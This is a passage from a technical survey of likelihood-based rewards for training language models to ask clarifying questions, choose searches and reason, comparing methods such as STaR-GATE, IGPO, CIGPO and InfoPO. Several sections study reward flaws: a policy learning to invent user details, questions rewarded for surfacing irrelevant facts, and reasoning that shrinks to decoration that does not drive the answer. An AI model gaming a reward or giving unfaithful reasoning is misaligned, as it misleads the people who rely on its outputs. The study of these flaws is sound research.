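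In each round of training, the policy held ten conversations for each pairing of request and persona, questioning a user simulator, Mixtral 8x7B, that knew the persona. The trainers kept the conversation after which the frozen original model gave the reference answer the highest score, and the policy used it to write its own response to the request. The trainers then fine-tuned the original model on the policy's questions and response, leaving out the simulated user's replies so that the model would not learn to imitate users. The next round used the new policy and a different set of requests and personas.

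A version of the model trained only on questions lost the ability to respond and kept generating questions. Training on the response as well prevents this.

For testing, GPT-4 read a persona and chose the more suitable of two responses, one from the trained model and one from the original, each written after that model's own conversation. After two rounds, the trained model won 72 per cent of about 300 comparisons. It won less often with simulators not used in training. With Mistral 7B as the user, it won 65 per cent after two rounds, and with Gemma 7B its win rate peaked at 62 per cent after one round. So the questions were not tailored to one simulator, but no real users took part.

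Much of the gain behind the 72 per cent win rate came from better use of the replies rather than from the questions. When the original model wrote the responses from the trained model's conversations, the win rate reached only 57 per cent. The reference answers also became more probable with each round, but part of that rise appeared even when the replies came from the wrong persona.

The reference answers may not need to come from GPT-4. In an exploratory run, Llama 3 8B wrote the references, asked the questions and played the user. The trained model won 65 per cent of comparisons after one round, against 66 per cent when GPT-4 wrote the references.

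STaR-GATE discards nine conversations out of ten, including the worst ones, which could show the model what to avoid. Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, also train on the worst. They first fine-tune the policy on the best conversations, as in STaR-GATE, and then sample new ones. For each pairing, they use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the highest-scoring new conversation more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one. The training objective has separate terms for the questions and the final response, so trainers can adjust their relative weight.

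| Win rate against the original model | One order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | 82.0 | 65.7 | 73.8 |
| DPO without the first fine-tuning | 73.7 | 49.0 | 61.3 |
| TO-GATE | 89.9 | 76.3 | 83.1 |

GPT-4 again judged the responses, and its choice depended heavily on which response came first, so Dou and Liu had it judge every pair in both orders. Their figure for STaR-GATE is close to the original 72 per cent. This is a useful replication, although they used the same request dataset and the same type of simulator.

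DPO by itself did worse than STaR-GATE, so adding bad examples is not enough. Dou and Liu attribute this to noise in the automatically generated conversations. A conversation can get the lowest score of ten because the reply to a sensible question was unhelpful, and DPO then teaches the policy to avoid that question. Starting from a policy that already asks reasonable questions seems to reduce the problem. In their ablations, the win rate fell by 5.7 points without the part of the method that trains the questions, and by 2.1 points without the part that trains the final response.

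### Deciding whether to ask

In both methods the policy always asks something, but Deng and colleagues trained a model that could also ask nothing. Their clarifier, Qwen3 1.7B, works alongside a separate agent in τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use a company's software tools to handle requests from simulated customers. They trained it on 2,676 decision points from retail tasks. At each point, they sampled eight candidates from the clarifier, each either a question or a decision not to ask, and compared the candidates' rewards to train it.

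The table shows the results with Qwen3 8B as the agent. Deng and colleagues tested on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, which the clarifier had not been trained on, and averaged three runs. A step is one turn by the agent, the user or the clarifier.

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Questions per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 0 | 24.2 |
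| Untrained 1.7B | 16.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 4.2 | 28.1 |
| Trained on a judge model's scores | 18.3 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 2.9 | 29.6 |
| Trained without the prior term | 15.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 2.4 | 29.2 |
| Trained on the full reward | 18.3 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 1.3 | 25.1 |

Training most clearly reduced the number of questions per task, from 4.2 to 1.3. The evidence for better task success is weaker. The gain over having no clarifier is about two more retail tasks and one or two more airline tasks per run. One airline task changes the airline score by 2 points.

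The agent also limited what good questions could achieve. Even when the customer stated the complete goal at the start, average success was only 18.0 per cent, and the trained clarifier came close to that figure. In one case that Deng and colleagues describe, the clarifier established whether a customer's budget covered the upgrade alone or the total cost, but the agent had already carried out the upgrade without asking for confirmation, which broke the airline's rules.

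The clarifier may also have learned to ask too little. In a separate test with forced clarification, Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions. Average success peaked at over 21 per cent with an intermediate limit, which is higher than the score with complete information. They suggest that agents can handle complicated constraints better when given them in stages. With so few tasks, chance could also explain a difference of 3 points.

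The same clarifier helped other agents without further training. Across five agents, including the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, average success rose from 23.6 per cent without a clarifier to a reported 27.3 per cent, although the individual agents' scores average 27.0. Every agent improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, rising from 33.3 to 39.7 per cent, but it reached 39.6 with an untrained 8B clarifier. The untrained clarifier asked 2.7 questions per task and the trained one 0.7, so training left the user with fewer questions to answer but barely changed this agent's success rate.

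Training curves support the claim that the clarifier learned to obtain information. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 nats per token by step 200. The goal's log-probability before the exchange fluctuated but did not rise, while the gap between it and the log-probability after the exchange widened. If the scorer, which shared the clarifier's weights, had only learned the wording of typical goals, the log-probability before the exchange should have risen too.

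### The ablation without the prior term

One row of the table appears to contradict the cancellation result. In their ablation, Deng and colleagues dropped the prior, their term for the goal's log-probability before the exchange. All eight candidates at a decision point share this prior, so removing it should not change the group-relative advantages. Yet average success fell from 17.8 to 12.8 per cent, and the number of questions rose from 1.3 to 2.4.

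The score for staying silent may explain this. Silence scores zero under the full reward, but Deng and colleagues do not state what it scored in the ablation. That score matters in exchanges like their sneaker example, where one question asked only for confirmation and another asked about payment.

| Candidate | Full reward | Ablation, if silence scores the prior | Ablation, if silence scores zero |
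|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | −3.26 | 0 |
| Ask for confirmation | −0.05 | −3.32 | −3.32 |
| Ask about payment | +0.65 | −2.62 | −2.62 |

If asking no question is scored at the reference answer's prior log-probability, the differences between the candidates, and therefore the advantages, are the same as under the full reward. If asking no question is scored at zero, it scores higher than even the useful question, because log-probabilities are negative. A clarifier trained that way should have stopped asking almost completely, which does not fit the 2.4 questions per task.

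A third possible explanation is the prompts. The scorer uses one prompt for the history alone and another with an extra line for the question and reply. If the ablation ran silent candidates through the second prompt with that line empty, that could have shifted their scores relative to those of the questions. Chance could also plausibly explain the result, since the two trained clarifiers differ by about three retail tasks and four airline tasks. The ablation is therefore poor evidence that subtracting the prior improves learning in itself. It does show that giving silence a well-defined score is useful, and the subtraction does this automatically.

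### Credit for each search

Search agents may take many turns before they answer, so a reward for the final answer gives little information about which search helped. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced IGPO, which rewards each turn except the last by the rise in the true answer's average log-probability per token. The reward for the last turn is the F1 score of the agent's answer, which measures its word overlap with the true answer.

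Scoring the answer after every turn could be slow, so the code appends one copy of the true answer per turn to the end of the trace and scores all the copies in one forward pass. Each copy is conditioned only on the text up to its own turn. Wang and colleagues measured an increase in training-step time of less than 0.02 per cent.

The models were Qwen2.5 Instruct models trained with a live Google search tool, up to ten turns per question and 16 traces per group. The table gives the average F1 score on seven question-answering datasets. Training on the final answer alone is ordinary GRPO.

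| Reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Gain per turn only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The likelihood gain by itself trained the agents about as well as the score for the final answer, even though it never rewarded the answer the agent gave. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, especially for the smaller model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every final answer earns the same reward, which are more common with weaker models. The gains were also larger on questions that require several facts. The 7B model's score rose from 57.7 with GRPO to 72.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of such questions, but only from 77.0 to 80.6 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA.

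An independent test found a much smaller benefit. In *A²TGPO*, Chen and colleagues trained three models with a local search engine and measured how often their answers exactly matched the true answer. The table shows average scores on four multi-hop datasets.

| Model | GRPO | IGPO | A²TGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 46.0 | 44.9 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.2 | 43.4 | 45.8 |

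Wang and colleagues found that IGPO beat GRPO by 8.3 points with a Qwen2.5 7B model, but Chen and colleagues found a lead of only 0.2 points. With Qwen3 4B, IGPO did worse than GRPO, and the whole drop came from 2WikiMultihopQA, the dataset on which Wang and colleagues found the largest gain.

The search tools, metrics and versions of IGPO all differed. Wang and colleagues use changes in log-probability and normalise these separately from the final-answer rewards. Chen and colleagues describe IGPO as using changes in probability and normalising both kinds of reward together. A search that raises the answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 receives a reward of 2.3 nats with log-probability but only 0.009 with probability. Multi-hop questions often begin with such steps, because the first document usually identifies only an intermediate fact. The baseline in *A²TGPO* may therefore be weaker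 than the method that Wang and colleagues tested.

Chen and colleagues blame the pooling of gains across turns. The first search usually raises the answer's probability more than later ones, because the agent starts with no evidence. Suppose first searches gain 2 bits on average and second searches 0.5, so that the pooled mean is 1.25. A poor first search that gains 1.5 bits is above this mean, while a good second search that gains 1 bit is below it. If training compares each search only with others at the same turn, the poor one is 0.5 bits below average and the good one is 0.5 bits above. The published version of IGPO has the same problem, because it pools the gains from all turns.

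Comparing turns by position raised the 4B model's average from 44.9 to 46.3, and rescaling the accumulated gains raised it to 46.7. The last change raised it to 48.1 by adjusting clipping, which limits how much one update can alter the probability of a turn. *A²TGPO* relaxes that limit for turns with high gains and tightens it for turns with low ones. This change accounted for nearly half of the improvement over IGPO.

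A²TGPO's advantage over DAPO, the best method without per-turn rewards, is smaller than it looks from the table. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that samples more traces and discards groups with identical rewards. It scored 0.9 to 2.2 points below A²TGPO on multi-hop questions, and on single-hop questions only 0.1 points below with Qwen3 4B and 0.4 with Qwen3 8B. However, DAPO uses about three times as many traces per training step, so rewarding per-turn gains may still take less compute.

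Two other methods use the per-turn signal differently. *TIPS* (Xie et al.) measures the correct answer's likelihood under a teacher model and adds the changes to the reward through potential-based shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. IGPO gives no such guarantee, because a policy can earn its per-turn rewards by making the right answer more probable and still answer wrongly. With Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, TIPS raised average exact match by 11.8 per cent and F1 by 13.6 per cent relative to PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* uses the per-turn gains in likelihood to favour informative traces when the number of traces is limited.

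### Reading from a fixed set of documents

*CIGPO* tests the per-turn reward in a simpler setting, where the agent chooses documents from a fixed set. The agent, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, answers multi-hop questions from the HotpotQA dataset in at most three turns. CIGPO's scorer is frozen, so the reward for each document doesn't drift as the policy changes. The reward for the last turn is the F1 score, or −2 if the output breaks the required format. The weight on the document rewards rises from 0.1 to 0.3 during training so the agent can learn the format first.

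The table compares CIGPO with GRPO on 1,000 test questions. GRPO used only the reward for the last turn. An answer with broken formatting scores zero on F1 and exact match.

| Training step | GRPO, F1 | GRPO, format errors | CIGPO, F1 | CIGPO, format errors | CIGPO, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.430 | 21.1% | 0.429 | 31.5% | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 90.5% | 0.432 | 4.4% | 0.242 |
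| 150 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.471 | 6.6% | 0.217 |
| 200 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.518 | 12.3% | 0.150 |

CIGPO and GRPO were level at step 50. GRPO then collapsed while CIGPO kept improving, so CIGPO finished ahead of the best GRPO checkpoint, 0.518 to 0.430. By the end, every trace from the GRPO model received the same penalty, so all advantages were zero and the model could not recover.

Each group contained only two traces, the minimum for a comparison. The GRPO model broke the format on 90.5 per cent of test questions at step 100. If format errors were equally common in training and independent of each other, both traces in a group would fail 82 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for all 16 traces in a group of the size Wang and colleagues used. *CIGPO* acknowledges that the deadlock may partly be an artefact of the small groups.

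Zero advantages also do not explain how the collapse began. At an error rate of 21 per cent, about a third of pairs would still have contained one valid and one invalid trace, and training on those pairs should have discouraged errors. Something else must have destabilised the GRPO run between steps 50 and 100. Each method was trained only once, so the collapse could have been bad luck.

CIGPO's exact-match score fell from 0.242 to 0.150 while its F1 score rose from 0.432 to 0.518. One explanation is that the agent increasingly found the right facts but gave them in longer or different wording, which lowers F1 only slightly. However, the exact-match figures look unreliable, because at step 50 exact match was zero even though 42 per cent of answers had an F1 score above 0.5. Format errors also rose from 4.4 to 12.3 per cent after step 100. As a result, the average final-answer reward, including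 the penalty for these errors, fell from 0.344 to 0.272, so the last checkpoint was not the best by that measure.

No ablation separates the effect of the likelihood reward from the effects of its gradually rising weight and the separate normalisation of the two rewards. *CIGPO* suggests that any signal that varies between traces might have prevented the deadlock. The experiment therefore shows that some reward for each turn helps, but gives little evidence that it has to be a likelihood reward. Normalisation seems to matter. A preliminary run that normalised the two rewards together and limited each gain to between −0.5 and 0.5 produced only 2 per cent correct answers, though it is unclear which change was responsible.

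### Methods that need no reference answer

All these methods need a known goal or answer during training. BED-LLM (Choudhury et al., 2025) needs neither training nor a known goal, because it estimates each question's expected information gain during the conversation. In the recipe example, a method of this kind would compare several questions by predicting how users with each of the four diets would reply. It would then ask the question whose replies should most reduce uncertainty about the user's diet. The estimate averages over possible replies instead of depending on one lucky or unlucky reply.

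The drawbacks are the computation before every question and the reliance on the model's own beliefs. If those beliefs leave out the possibility that the user is vegan, the model has no reason to ask a question that would reveal it. A likelihood reward would correct this omission in training, because the reference answers for vegan users would stay improbable until the policy asked. The clarifier of Deng and colleagues avoids the computation before each question because it was trained to write the question directly.

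In InfoPO, Kong and colleagues also train the agent, but they reward a question for how much the user's reply changes the agent's next action. For example, if the agent asks where a flight should leave from, the user says Boston, and the agent then searches for flights from Boston, that search is much more probable with the reply than without it, so the question earns a high reward.

A gate controls the balance between this reward and the one for completing the task. It gives the information reward the most weight when all traces in a group get the same result, and less as the results diverge. Groups with identical results are common early in training. For Qwen2.5 7B, they made up 31 per cent of groups on ColBench, where the agent asks about a programming task and hidden tests check its code. They made up 76 per cent on τ²-Bench, a harder successor to τ-Bench.

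Kong and colleagues trained two models on these benchmarks and on UserGym, a collection of eight conversational tasks. The table gives average scores, which mix success rates with scores on other scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| InfoPO without the task reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Best competing training method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
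| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |

The complete method did best with both models. On ColBench, the 7B model's code passed 53.4 per cent of the hidden tests with this method, compared with 45.7 per cent with the best competing method. On τ²-Bench, the same model still completed fewer than one task in five, and the complete method led the others by about 1 point.

Without the task reward, InfoPO improved the 7B model only a little and made the 4B model slightly worse. IGPO without its final-answer reward did about as well as ordinary GRPO. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but this contrast is expected, because IGPO rewards searches that raise the probability of the true answer, while InfoPO rewards a change in the agent's next action whether or not the change is an improvement.

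InfoPO therefore still needs a way to check success, such as hidden tests, even though it needs no reference answer. Its extra scoring made training take about 1.6 times as long on average, while IGPO's scoring added almost no time.

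## Validation studies: does a higher reward mean a better trace?

A policy can improve even on poor feedback, so benchmark gains alone cannot validate the reward. A more direct test is to score finished traces with the reward and compare the scores with a separate judgement of the traces' quality. In such tests, the reward is good at identifying traces that reach a correct short answer, but the evidence that it identifies good reasoning or good questions is weaker.

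### Human labels

Yu and colleagues compared RLPR's reward, the mean token probability of the reference answer, with human judgements. They sampled eight responses per question from a publicly released model, and annotators marked each one right or wrong. They kept 50 mathematics questions and 50 general ones, each with at least one right and one wrong response, and ranked the eight responses to each question by reward.

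Agreement was measured by AUC, the chance that a correct response scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

| Scoring method | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Verifier model | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Sequence likelihood, 0.5B scorer | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Mean token probability, 0.5B scorer | 0.94 | 0.89 |
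| Mean token probability, 7B scorer | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Mean token probability, 72B scorer | 0.95 | 0.91 |

On general questions, the reward matched the annotators' judgements far better than either the rules or the verifier. A checker that outputs only 0 or 1 has an AUC of ½(1 + c − w), where c is the share of correct responses it accepts and w is the share of wrong responses it accepts. If the rules never accepted a wrong response, an AUC of 0.61 would mean they accepted only about 22 per cent of the correct ones. This fits Yu and colleagues' explanation that rules miss correct answers in unfamiliar wording. All the methods did well on mathematics, and the differences between them are too small to rank them on 50 questions.

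The annotators judged answers, but the reward scores the reasoning that comes before the answer. Most reasoning ends by stating a conclusion, so a scorer can do well just by comparing that conclusion with the reference. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the task is to order four acids from weakest to strongest, and one trace swaps the middle two. The scorer gives a low probability to the token in the reference answer where the two orders diverge, which requires no knowledge of chemistry. The 0.5B scorer's strong result also suggests that the test mostly requires matching conclusions, because a model that small would struggle to follow difficult science.

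Annotators would count a trace as correct even if it reached the right conclusion through faulty steps, and such a trace would probably earn a high reward too. The test is therefore good evidence that the reward can detect a correct answer in varied wording, but it provides little evidence about whether the reasoning was sound.

AUC also leaves out questions on which every response was wrong, because it requires both correct and incorrect responses. A graded reward should help most on those questions. Yu and colleagues argue that if the reference answer is 200, a response of 199 is generally better than one of 1. That is plausible when the error is a small arithmetic slip, but the labels can't be used to test it because both responses are marked wrong.

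Ranking traces well does not guarantee good training either. Sequence likelihood had an AUC of 0.81 on general questions, compared with 0.61 for the rules. Yet when Yu and colleagues trained a model with each, sequence likelihood lowered its TheoremQA score and the rules raised it. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas training also depends on their size. For example, taking a root of every likelihood keeps the order for a question but can greatly change how far one trace's score is from the others. The traces also change during training, so a reward that ranks a fixed sample well may rank later traces badly.

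The AUC figures apply only to questions whose answers people can mark right or wrong, so they don't show how well the reward works on long answers.

*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) describes a related check on a model that reasons about which image people would prefer. The check removes the final answer from each trace, gives the rest to a frozen model called the listener, and records the probability the listener assigns to the correct image. Removing the final answer makes the test somewhat stricter, although the reasoning may still state a preference earlier. The reasoning model's accuracy fell sharply as the listener's scores diverged from its own, so disagreement between the two models is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show which parts of the reasoning were at fault.

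### The agent's final answer

*CIGPO* compares its reward for reading documents with the outcome of each trace. The table groups the traces by the F1 score of the agent's final answer. The multiplier converts the average gain from nats into a change in probability.

| Outcome | Traces | Average total gain | Multiplier | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (F1 above 0.5) | 1,811 | 4.06 nats | 58 | 1.5 |
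| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 nats | 27 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | 1,251 | 2.10 nats | 8 | 1.3 |
| Malformed | 520 | 2.97 nats | 19 | 2.0 |

The average gain was highest for correct traces and lowest for wrong ones, as expected if the reward identifies useful documents. But the F1 score is a weaker check than a human label because it depends on the same reference answer as the gain. If that answer is wrong or oddly worded, both measures will be wrong in the same way. *CIGPO* also doesn't report the spread around these averages. Individual gains ranged from about −17 to +29 nats, so the groups may overlap substantially.

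*CIGPO* warns that correct traces may have higher gains because their questions are easier. This could explain the whole pattern. Suppose the documents always produce a gain of 5 nats on an easy question and 1 nat on a hard one, and the agent answers 80 per cent of the easy questions correctly and 30 per cent of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, correct traces average 3.9 nats and wrong ones 1.9, close to the reported figures. But every attempt at a given question has the same gain, so the reward would not help to choose between them.

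Question difficulty can also have the opposite effect, lowering the average gain of correct traces. If the scorer already gives the answer a probability of 0.5, no document can add more than 0.69 nats to its log-probability, and an agent will often answer such questions correctly.

Comparing several attempts at the same question removes this confound, as Yu and colleagues did with their human labels. Group-relative training also compares attempts at the same question, so agreement between reward and trace quality within a question matters most in practice. The counts in *CIGPO* are consistent with one attempt per question from each of four checkpoints, minus a few traces that could not be parsed. These attempts could be compared within each question, but the comparison would mix differences between attempts with differences between checkpoints.

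Malformed traces had a higher average gain than wrong ones, even though their answers received no credit, because they included more reading. The average gain divided by the average number of turns is about 1.5 nats per turn for malformed traces and 1.6 for wrong ones. The comparison is also partly between an early policy and later ones, since more than half of the format errors came from the earliest checkpoint.

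The malformed traces are only weak evidence against the reward. An agent can find the right document and then leave a tag unclosed, and the reward for reading that document is still correct. The trainer may still want to withhold it because the trace as a whole was useless. *CIGPO* suggests excluding malformed turns when normalising the gains.

### More probable references, worse responses

STaR-GATE (Andukuri et al.) measured both the log-probability of the reference answer after a conversation and the win rate of the response that followed, as judged by GPT-4. The two measures diverged in three of the paper's experiments.

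| Version | Log-probability of the reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Rose | 72% after two rounds |
| Training on questions only | Rose slightly less | Fell |
| Training on questions and reference answers | Rose slightly more | Fell, then settled at 50% |
| Full method's questions, original model's responses | Same conversations as the full method | 57% after two rounds, 50% after three |

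Training on questions only raised the reward, which scores the conversation, but the win rate fell because the policy had forgotten how to respond. GPT-4 was often comparing a question with an actual answer, so the falling win rate doesn't show whether the questions were good.

Training on the reference answers caused a different fault in the responses. Those answers draw on the user's full profile, so they contain details that never came up in the conversation. Andukuri and colleagues think the policy learned to make up such details.

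The log-probability in this version is harder to interpret. Andukuri and colleagues define it as computed by the frozen original model, so learning the reference answers could raise it only by changing the questions. Yet they expected it to rise because the policy learns to generate the reference answers directly, a reason that applies only if the trained model computes the log-probability. In that case, the higher value mainly shows that the model had learned what reference answers look like.

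The experiment with the original model's responses raises the most serious doubt about the reward. The trained model's questions made the reference answer more probable under the original model, but they hardly improved the responses that model wrote. The same frozen model scored the conversations and wrote the responses, so a loss of ability during training cannot explain this result. With about 300 comparisons, a win rate of 57 per cent is probably better than chance, but the advantage disappeared a round later.

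Andukuri and colleagues attribute this to the original model never having learned to use the conversation. However, the model did use it to some extent when scoring, since the reference was more probable after replies from the right user than after replies from a different one. Teacher forcing may explain the difference. One of their invented users, Zara, is an astrophysicist who finds sailing calming, and her reference answer about preparing for a job interview mentions both facts. Once sailing appears in the reference, a scorer that has read about Zara's sailing in the conversation can easily predict the next words. When the same model writes its own response, it has to introduce sailing itself.

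The reward can also favor questions about irrelevant details if the reference answer contains them, and better responses would not fix this. Zara's reference answer tells her to prepare for unexpected interview questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A question that led Zara to mention the letters would make this sentence more probable and earn a reward, but it would hardly help her get the job.

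The low win rate could therefore come from unhelpful questions, poor use of good replies, or both. A stronger model could help separate these explanations by writing responses from both sets of conversations. If its responses were clearly better after the trained model's questions, those questions would have obtained useful information that the original model failed to use.

### Likelihood or a matching answer

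*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) avoided much of this problem by having a separate model answer after every clarification. All versions of the questioner built on the same base model used the same answering model, so differences in their results reflect the questions.

The study used short, ambiguous factual questions. In one example, "football" could mean two sports. For each question, the questioner proposed six clarifying questions. Each acceptable answer had its own simulated user, who replied to the clarifying questions. The answering model then tried to give that user the right answer.

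Zhang and colleagues ranked the six candidates in three ways and used DPO to train a version of the questioner on each ranking. The likelihood ranking summed the likelihood of each user's reference answer after that user's reply, an approach they credit to STaR-GATE. The match ranking counted how many users received exactly the right answer. The third ranking used a general reward model whose input was only the clarifying question and what came before it. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions, with GPT-4 playing the users.

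| Ranking used in training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| General reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Likelihood | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Match | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Likelihood did better than fine-tuning with all three models, so it contains useful information about which question to ask. Matching beat likelihood by 5.6 points with Llama 2, 2.4 with Gemma and 0.6 with Llama 3. On ambiguous questions alone, its lead was between 1.8 and 4.3 points. With Llama 2, likelihood did slightly worse than the general reward model, which had no access to the later turns.

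Ranking questions by likelihood can disagree with ranking them by accuracy, because a correct answer's probability counts toward the likelihood score even when the model finds a wrong answer more likely. Suppose two users want different answers. After question A, each user's correct answer has a probability of 0.45, but a wrong answer has 0.50. After question B, the first user's correct answer has a probability of 0.60 and the second user's has 0.05. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it answers neither user correctly after A and one user correctly after B. Adding the probabilities of the correct answers still ranks A higher, by 0.90 to 0.65, as does adding their log-probabilities. If the model instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, A would be the better question.

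Matching also had an advantage in this test because it ranks questions by nearly the same measure as the final score. The result is a good reason to use matching when answers are short enough to check, but not for a personalised essay or the next chapter of a novel, where an exact match will almost never occur.

With Llama 3, the likelihood ranking raised the F1 score from 37.6 to 43.5 even on unambiguous questions, where there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user knew the answer, and its replies may have hinted at it even though Zhang and colleagues removed test replies that contained it. The F1 scores therefore measure how well a question draws out helpful replies from a simulator, which may differ from how well it clarifies a real user's intent.

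### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A correct answer at the end of a trace does not prove that the reasoning produced it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using models trained with an answer checker. Their measure of causal importance is closely related to a likelihood reward, though they did not test such a reward.

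One study cut off a model's reasoning after each token, forced it to answer immediately, and recorded the probability of its original answer. The causal importance score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between these probabilities and the probability after the full reasoning. If the probability is the same at every point, the score is zero, because the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through, the score is about 0.18 nats.

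A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues removed any explicit statement of the answer from each trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. A trace counts as sufficient if the model gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient, since a trace can pass with important steps missing.

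They trained Qwen2.5 3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems that a program can check. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On one task that required several matrix operations, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

To test whether such reasoning helped, they trained the same model to answer without it. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average about 5 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly, but on the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate. The low scores therefore correctly identified tasks on which the reasoning generally didn't help.

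Such decoration would raise the likelihood only slightly, but group-relative training does not penalise a small gain if the other traces are equally useless. When the policy is also the scorer, the second gradient term can still raise the reward by teaching the model to answer directly. This probably explains why the traces shrank when Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained 3B models on long answers.

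A frozen scorer rules out that route, but we still only know that the trace affects the scorer's prediction. The policy may reach its own answer in some other way, so the trace's causal importance has to be measured on the policy itself.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found two ways to raise causal importance and sufficiency. The first was to fine-tune the model on a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, fine-tuning on 64 examples led to a causal importance of about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without them, and sufficiency reached about 0.65. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which improved both without lowering accuracy. A reward for causal importance encourages the model to depend on its reasoning whether or not the reasoning is right, so training still needs a separate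 reward for correct answers.

### Which parts of a trace help

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stopped individual traces at different points, had the model finish each trace 128 times from each point, and measured how often it reached the correct answer. They call this proportion the potential.

The potential of a partial trace is measured by letting the model continue reasoning before it answers, while a likelihood reward scores the reference answer immediately. Suppose a step turns a hard problem into an easy equation. The likelihood gain for that step is small, because the model may still do badly if it has to answer without solving the equation. The potential rises at once, because the model can go on to solve it. The potential is therefore a better measure of a step's value, but estimating it takes many full samples, while computing the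 likelihood takes one forward pass.

Bachmann and colleagues prove that the potential, averaged over traces that end correctly, never falls from one token to the next. But on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the potential rose steadily in only 15 to 45 per cent of individual correct traces, depending on the model. The table gives the share of correct traces with each pattern. A tangent is a sharp drop in the potential, and a late spike is a rise at the very end after a long period near zero.

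| Model | Steady rise | Tangent | Late spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 15% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Bachmann and colleagues interpret most late spikes as lucky guesses. In one trace, Qwen3 0.6B reasoned at length without making progress, then output the correct answer, 80, along with a statement that its reasoning did not support it. An answer checker would give this trace full marks. A likelihood reward would be low if the guess appeared only in the final answer, which the reward does not score. If the guess appeared in the reasoning, the reward would be high because the scorer's input would include the guess.

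The potential also depends on which steps are hard for a particular model. When Qwen2.5 1.5B set up a system of equations and solved it for one variable, the potential rose only slightly. It rose much more when the model substituted that value to find the second variable, which most people would consider the easier step. The model could already do the first part reliably, so completing it removed little uncertainty about the result. A high gain therefore identifies a step that this model often gets wrong, which is useful for training but doesn't measure good reasoning in general.

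Some of the useful steps in a trace carry over to other models. Qwen3 0.6B solved more AIME 2025 problems when it received the first 20 per cent of a trace from Qwen3 32B, and it also benefited from traces by GPT-OSS 20B, a model from a different family. This is encouraging for methods with a separate scorer.

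## Controlled comparisons of length and style effects

Two traces with the same useful content can earn different rewards if one is longer or sounds more like the reference answer. These differences come from the calibration gap, the part of the reward that reflects the scorer's errors, so only experiments can show how large they are.

### The length of the reference answer

The policy cannot change the reference answer, so it cannot exploit that answer's length. Reference length only affects how much each training example counts. If a trace raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 nats, the total gain is 0.1 nats for a five-token answer and 10 nats for a 500-token proof. Under RLOO, the proof would produce a weight update about a hundred times larger unless the trainer divided the reward by the answer's length.

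Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained with RLOO, using the log-probability reward with and without dividing it by the reference answer's length. With 32 traces per question, the two versions differed by less than one point in greedy success on mathematics and by at most 0.02 in perplexity on long answers. Dividing by length therefore made little difference in these experiments, but no run mixed five-token answers with whole proofs, the case in which it should matter most.

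The per-token average has its own bias. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* that language models give higher probabilities to later tokens, because more context comes before them. A long reference therefore tends to have a better per-token average than a short one, whatever the trace contains. This would distort comparisons of raw scores across prompts, but not comparisons between traces for the same reference.

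### Reasoning that shrinks to almost nothing

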